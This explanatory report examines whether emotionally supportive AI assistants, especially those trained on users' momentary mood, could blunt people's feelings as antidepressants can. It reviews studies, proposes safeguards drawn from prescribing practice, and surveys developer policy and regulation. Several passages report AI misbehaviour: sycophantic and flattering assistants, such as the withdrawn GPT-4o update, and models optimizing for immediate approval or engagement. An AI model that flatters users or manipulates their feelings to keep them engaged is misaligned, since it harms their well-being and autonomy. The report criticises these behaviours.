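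Studies of real users come closer to measuring blunting. But *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) uses the same four outcomes as Fang and colleagues' paper on the month-long trial, and none of them covers pleasant feelings. Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users about pleasant and unpleasant feelings but averaged the answers with four other items. The six items were closely related (a reliability of 0.88 out of 1), but that doesn't by itself justify averaging them, because items that go together across people can still change in opposite directions when people start using an assistant.

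| Study | Pleasant feelings | Drive | Closeness to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* | No | No | Loneliness and socializing |
| Zhang and colleagues | One item, averaged with others | No | Support and belonging, averaged with others |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Not separately | Desire to connect socially | Loneliness and social health |
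| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Yes | Vigour, which is related | Loneliness and belonging |

The Flourish trial therefore comes closest to covering all three, although vigour is a feeling of energy, and someone can feel energetic without doing much. None of these studies appears to have tested whether people's reactions to good and bad events changed.

*Position* (2026) calls for voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, using established well-being scales, and for tests of whether repeated conversations increase regret or deepen reliance. Ruan and colleagues argue that gains in one part of life should not hide losses in another. That principle would keep a fall in distress from hiding a fall in joy, but their framework is conceptual and nobody has yet tested it in a trial.

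An automated benchmark could still be a useful first check if its scores predicted changes in real people's slopes. Two assistants would be too few to establish this, so researchers could train several versions with different amounts of mood reward, as Kirk and colleagues did with five levels of friendliness, and give each to a separate group. If the versions the benchmark rated worst also weakened people's reactions most, developers could use the benchmark to decide which new models need a full trial.

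## What should designers change, and when is calming a user right?

A trial could show that an assistant dulls people's feelings without showing that this is bad for them. Many of the blunted patients in Goodwin's survey considered the effect more positive than negative. Someone who has barely slept for a month because of panic may want the dulling that a healthy volunteer would call a side effect.

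### Protection in a crisis, burden in recovery

De las Cuevas argues that whether blunting is good or bad depends on the phase of the illness, the goals of the treatment and the patient's judgment. During an acute episode, weaker feelings can help a person stabilize and get through the day. In a long remission, when the drug is mainly meant to prevent a relapse, the patient may find the same dulling alienating. But people with a history of severe anxiety or unstable moods may still value it, and it can be a reason for them to stay on the drug. A doctor who treats all blunting as harmful could therefore risk a relapse by lowering the dose of a patient who was content with the blunting.

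The argument fits the calculations for common dampening, which raised a person's average mood in a bad week and lowered it in a good one. The evidence that patients change their minds in this way is weaker, coming mostly from interviews and one-off surveys. De las Cuevas calls for studies that follow patients over time.

Suppose a man learns at midnight that his brother has died. He can't sleep, and in the morning he has to drive to his parents' house. An assistant that keeps him company and helps him slow his breathing does him good, even if he feels less of everything for a few hours. Six months later, he still opens the chat every evening and gets the same soothing replies. Those replies may now be keeping him from phoning his sister, who misses their brother too.

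Short-term calming is easier to justify from an assistant than from a drug. An SSRI can take weeks to work and weeks to stop safely, while an assistant can comfort a grieving man tonight and help him with funeral arrangements tomorrow. But a doctor who sees him in person might notice that the crisis is over. An assistant has only what he types, and he has little reason to mention that he has recovered.

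An assistant can also calm someone without agreeing with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a sample reply to a frightened user who believed that aircraft overhead were stealing their thoughts. The reply acknowledged the fear but said plainly that no aircraft can do this. It then suggested slow breathing and naming nearby objects, and encouraged the user to talk to a friend or a professional.

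But some fear is useful. A woman who is afraid of a violent partner needs help getting away from him, and she might stay if she felt calmer. A reasonable rule is to calm people when a feeling stops them from doing what they need to do, and to be much more careful when it prompts them to do it. Such a rule is hard to apply, even for specialists. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

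### Safeguards borrowed from prescribing

Doctors have ways of managing a drug that helps but may also numb the patient, and most of these have a rough equivalent for AI assistants. No trial appears to have tested whether any of these equivalents would prevent an assistant from blunting users' emotions, so the case for them rests on analogy and on how serious their drawbacks would be.

The most important change is to stop using a person's momentary mood as a training reward, especially a score that counts only distress and so does nothing to protect joy. Developers could still measure mood to check for problems. But giving up the reward has drawbacks, because mood readings are quicker to collect and more plentiful than data on long-term outcomes. Denton and colleagues point out that diary and panel studies are difficult to run on a large scale, and that it is hard to trace a change in someone's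 life to one model behavior. *RLVER*'s gains in emotional support also suggest that an assistant trained without a mood reward might be clumsier with bereaved people.

Denton and colleagues would keep short-term feedback but balance it against longer-term measures. They would also have developers state whose welfare they are optimizing and over what period. Shi and colleagues want regulators to separate emotional support from engagement measures such as time spent, messages sent and return visits. This separation would be hard to apply to a general assistant, where practical and emotional conversations mix.

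Prescribers generally aim for the lowest dose that works, and designers could do the same with warmth. In the month-long steering trial, people given friendlier assistants were sadder to lose them but no better off emotionally, so making an assistant slightly cooler might do the average user little harm. But a user in crisis may close a chat that feels cold. Nobody knows what level of warmth, if any, causes blunting, so designers can set the level only by its benefits. An assistant should be warm enough that distressed people keep talking and accept practical help. It would make sense to reduce flattery before warmth, since in Cheng's experiments unwillingness to apologize was linked to endorsement and not to a friendly tone.

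De las Cuevas also advises doctors to ask about blunting at follow-up appointments instead of waiting for complaints. The questions should be neutral and open, because patients may have come to see their numbness as normal or may struggle to describe it. Every few weeks, an assistant could similarly ask people who often bring it their troubles what they wanted from the conversations and whether they are getting it. The bereaved man might realize that he had wanted help getting through the funeral. But the question could come at a bad moment or sound like a hint to go away, and a person who has become numb may answer that everything is fine.

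Such a review conflicts with another of Shi and colleagues' proposals, to limit what assistants remember between emotional conversations. They propose this because memory makes an assistant feel familiar and speeds up attachment. But an assistant with no record of why the man first came can't check whether that reason still applies. One compromise would be to save only a short note of his goal and the date, which he could read and delete.

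If the support no longer suits him, the assistant could offer a different style, much as a doctor might switch an emotionally blunted patient to another drug. It might help him plan a visit to his sister instead of comforting him, or ask about the good parts of his week. The offer does little harm unless it comes so often that it becomes nagging. But users may prefer a sycophantic style after a brief sample, as they did in Ibrahim's study. A week with each style would give them a better basis for choosing.

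Withdrawing a drug or an assistant also needs care. When a patient takes an antidepressant mainly to prevent relapse and finds the blunting a burden, De las Cuevas considers a planned and monitored withdrawal defensible. Many patients have withdrawal symptoms, which vary widely in severity and length. Losing an assistant hasn't been shown to have comparable physical effects, but some users clearly become attached. A company that retires a model could give several weeks' notice, let users keep their conversations, and avoid changing the tone overnight. If it reduced the assistant's warmth in steps, it should tell users, just as a doctor shouldn't secretly lower a patient's dose.

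A slow withdrawal also leaves people exposed to a harmful model for longer. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update three days after finishing the release, and tapering it over two months would have been worse. Gradual withdrawal better suits a model that people have used for a year and that the company is replacing for ordinary commercial reasons.

Finally, developers could tell people about known effects before they start using an assistant. De las Cuevas warns that if doctors don't mention blunting, patients may misinterpret the change in their feelings. Shi and colleagues propose telling new users that conversations may come to include emotional support and may reduce their preference for human company. They also propose that the assistant notify users when a practical conversation turns emotional. Developers could cite the month-long ChatGPT trial for the change in preference,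 but they would have to say that researchers haven't yet tested for blunting.

Notices have drawbacks and may not work. Some people report side effects because they expect them, and a notification that appears as someone begins to cry about a coworker could feel like a rebuff. Ibrahim's warning banner did little to reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence, so notices are a poor substitute for changing the assistant itself.

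### What developers do now

OpenAI has published the most detail about emotional reliance, which is closer to dependence than to blunting. In October 2025, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. More than 170 clinicians helped with this and with OpenAI's related work on psychosis, mania and suicide. The table shows the results for the newly updated model. The middle column comes from automated scoring of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations per row, and the last from clinicians' ratings.

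| | Weekly users showing possible signs | Replies that met OpenAI's standard, August and October versions of GPT-5 | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related emergencies | 0.07% | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

Among the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025, 0.15% would be 750,000 people. OpenAI warns that minor differences in method can change such low figures considerably. It also estimates that the update cut undesired replies about emotional reliance by about 80% in ordinary use. The clinicians' ratings are less impressive than the automated scores, although the two sets of results compare the new model with different older models. OpenAI notes in its technical report on the update that the tests are new and may change.

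These tests score replies, so they can't show whether users became less dependent, let alone whether they still enjoyed seeing friends. A sample reply to a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people illustrates the problem. The model says it wants to add to what people give the user, not replace it, which seems sensible. But it also says "I can be here anytime you want to think out loud", which offers the constant availability that worries Shi and colleagues.

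OpenAI has also worked on recognizing risks that become clear only over time, which is closer to what detecting blunting would require. But OpenAI says this work covers only self-harm and harm to others, and that it may extend it to biology and cybersecurity next. Its reminders to take breaks during long sessions wouldn't help someone who uses ChatGPT to calm down for ten minutes every night.

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The revision drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style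 adapt to people's preferences. Users can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one merely because it predicts they'd like to hear it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI criticizes both models that optimize for "immediate approval" and models that privately decide what a person really wants. In the passage's example, if a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it and help them think, but the decision remains theirs. Mowshowitz approves of much of the document but regrets that OpenAI played down kindness and love of humanity, which he doesn't regard as matters of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do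 in hard cases. For a mood-optimizing assistant, a hard case would be a user who calmly asks for the same comfort every night for a year.

Anthropic has approached the issue mainly through users' judgment and autonomy, and none of the work described here measures whether users' feelings have weakened. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) presents the study of 1.5 million conversations by Sharma and colleagues, and reports that the potential for disempowerment appears to be increasing. In July 2026, the company introduced a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude, similar to the review a prescriber might hold. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and allows Claude to give emotional support while showing concern that the person has other support too.

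Denton and colleagues work at Google, but their paper is research, not company policy, so it doesn't show how Google trains its assistant, Gemini.

### Rules on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers companies that offer companion chatbots to people in the state. Shi and colleagues say it requires safety measures, including transparency and protections for vulnerable users. For example, a company must disclose that its chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. They consider the law a good start but see two gaps. First, it focuses on companionship products, although people also get emotional support from general assistants. The researchers want lawmakers to clarify that it covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Second, it deals mainly with harm in a single conversation, whereas the change in preferences in the ChatGPT trial took a month.

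To detect slower changes, Shi and colleagues want regulators to make large platforms publish independent audits of whether heavy use of AI for emotional support goes with more loneliness or less contact between people. Auditors would struggle to separate cause from effect, and they wouldn't detect blunting unless they asked about pleasant feelings.

China's internet regulator addressed emotional dependence more directly in draft rules published in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene if users showed extreme emotions or signs of addiction. This could help people who can't stop using a companion, but the test for extreme emotions would probably miss a person whose feelings had faded. It would also give companies mood estimates that they could use as a training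 reward, so the rule should be paired with a ban on that use.

### Who decides what is good for the user?

Each of these safeguards may override what someone wants at the time. A woman who cares for her dying mother might prefer a very gentle assistant and accept feeling less for a year. If trials find that warmth harms the average user and the developer makes the assistant cooler, she loses something she values because of a risk that may not apply to her. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this danger and add that ideas of well-being differ between people and cultures. De las Cuevas similarly thinks doctors should follow a patient's informed preferences as they change, rather than impose a fixed idea of recovery.

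Leaving the matter to users isn't neutral either, because the company still chooses the default and may profit from frequent use. Elgan (2026) raises this objection in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, which discusses the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for teenagers in August 2026. OpenAI barred that version from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user, and Elgan argues that the company could protect adults in the same way and chooses not to. Adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves, but OpenAI could respect that by making the protection the default for everyone and letting adults switch it off if they want something warmer.

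Letting users choose explicitly has an advantage over inferring their wishes from ratings or mood. When the carer asks for gentleness, she can explain why and change her mind, but a system that infers her wishes from which replies calm her can't distinguish what she wants from what merely soothes her. The assistant can also revisit an explicit choice. If she asked for gentleness while her mother was dying, it can ask a few months after the funeral whether she still wants it.

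But even an explicit choice can be a poor guide. People in distress may choose whatever relieves it soonest, and people who have become numb may not notice what they have lost. Using an assistant can also change what people prefer. In the ChatGPT trial, for example, the preference for AI that people expressed at the end came partly from the month they had just spent using it. A choice is more trustworthy if the person makes it when they are calm, has tried an alternative, and confirms it after a week or two without the assistant. If the carer still prefers the gentle version after that, the developer has little reason to refuse her.

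Her choice also affects people who had no part in it. If her calm makes her less interested in her husband's news, he is worse off, and he may notice the change before she does. He doesn't get a veto over how she copes with her mother's death, but the effect on him is a reason for the assistant to ask how things are at home, as well as how she feels, when it reviews her goals.
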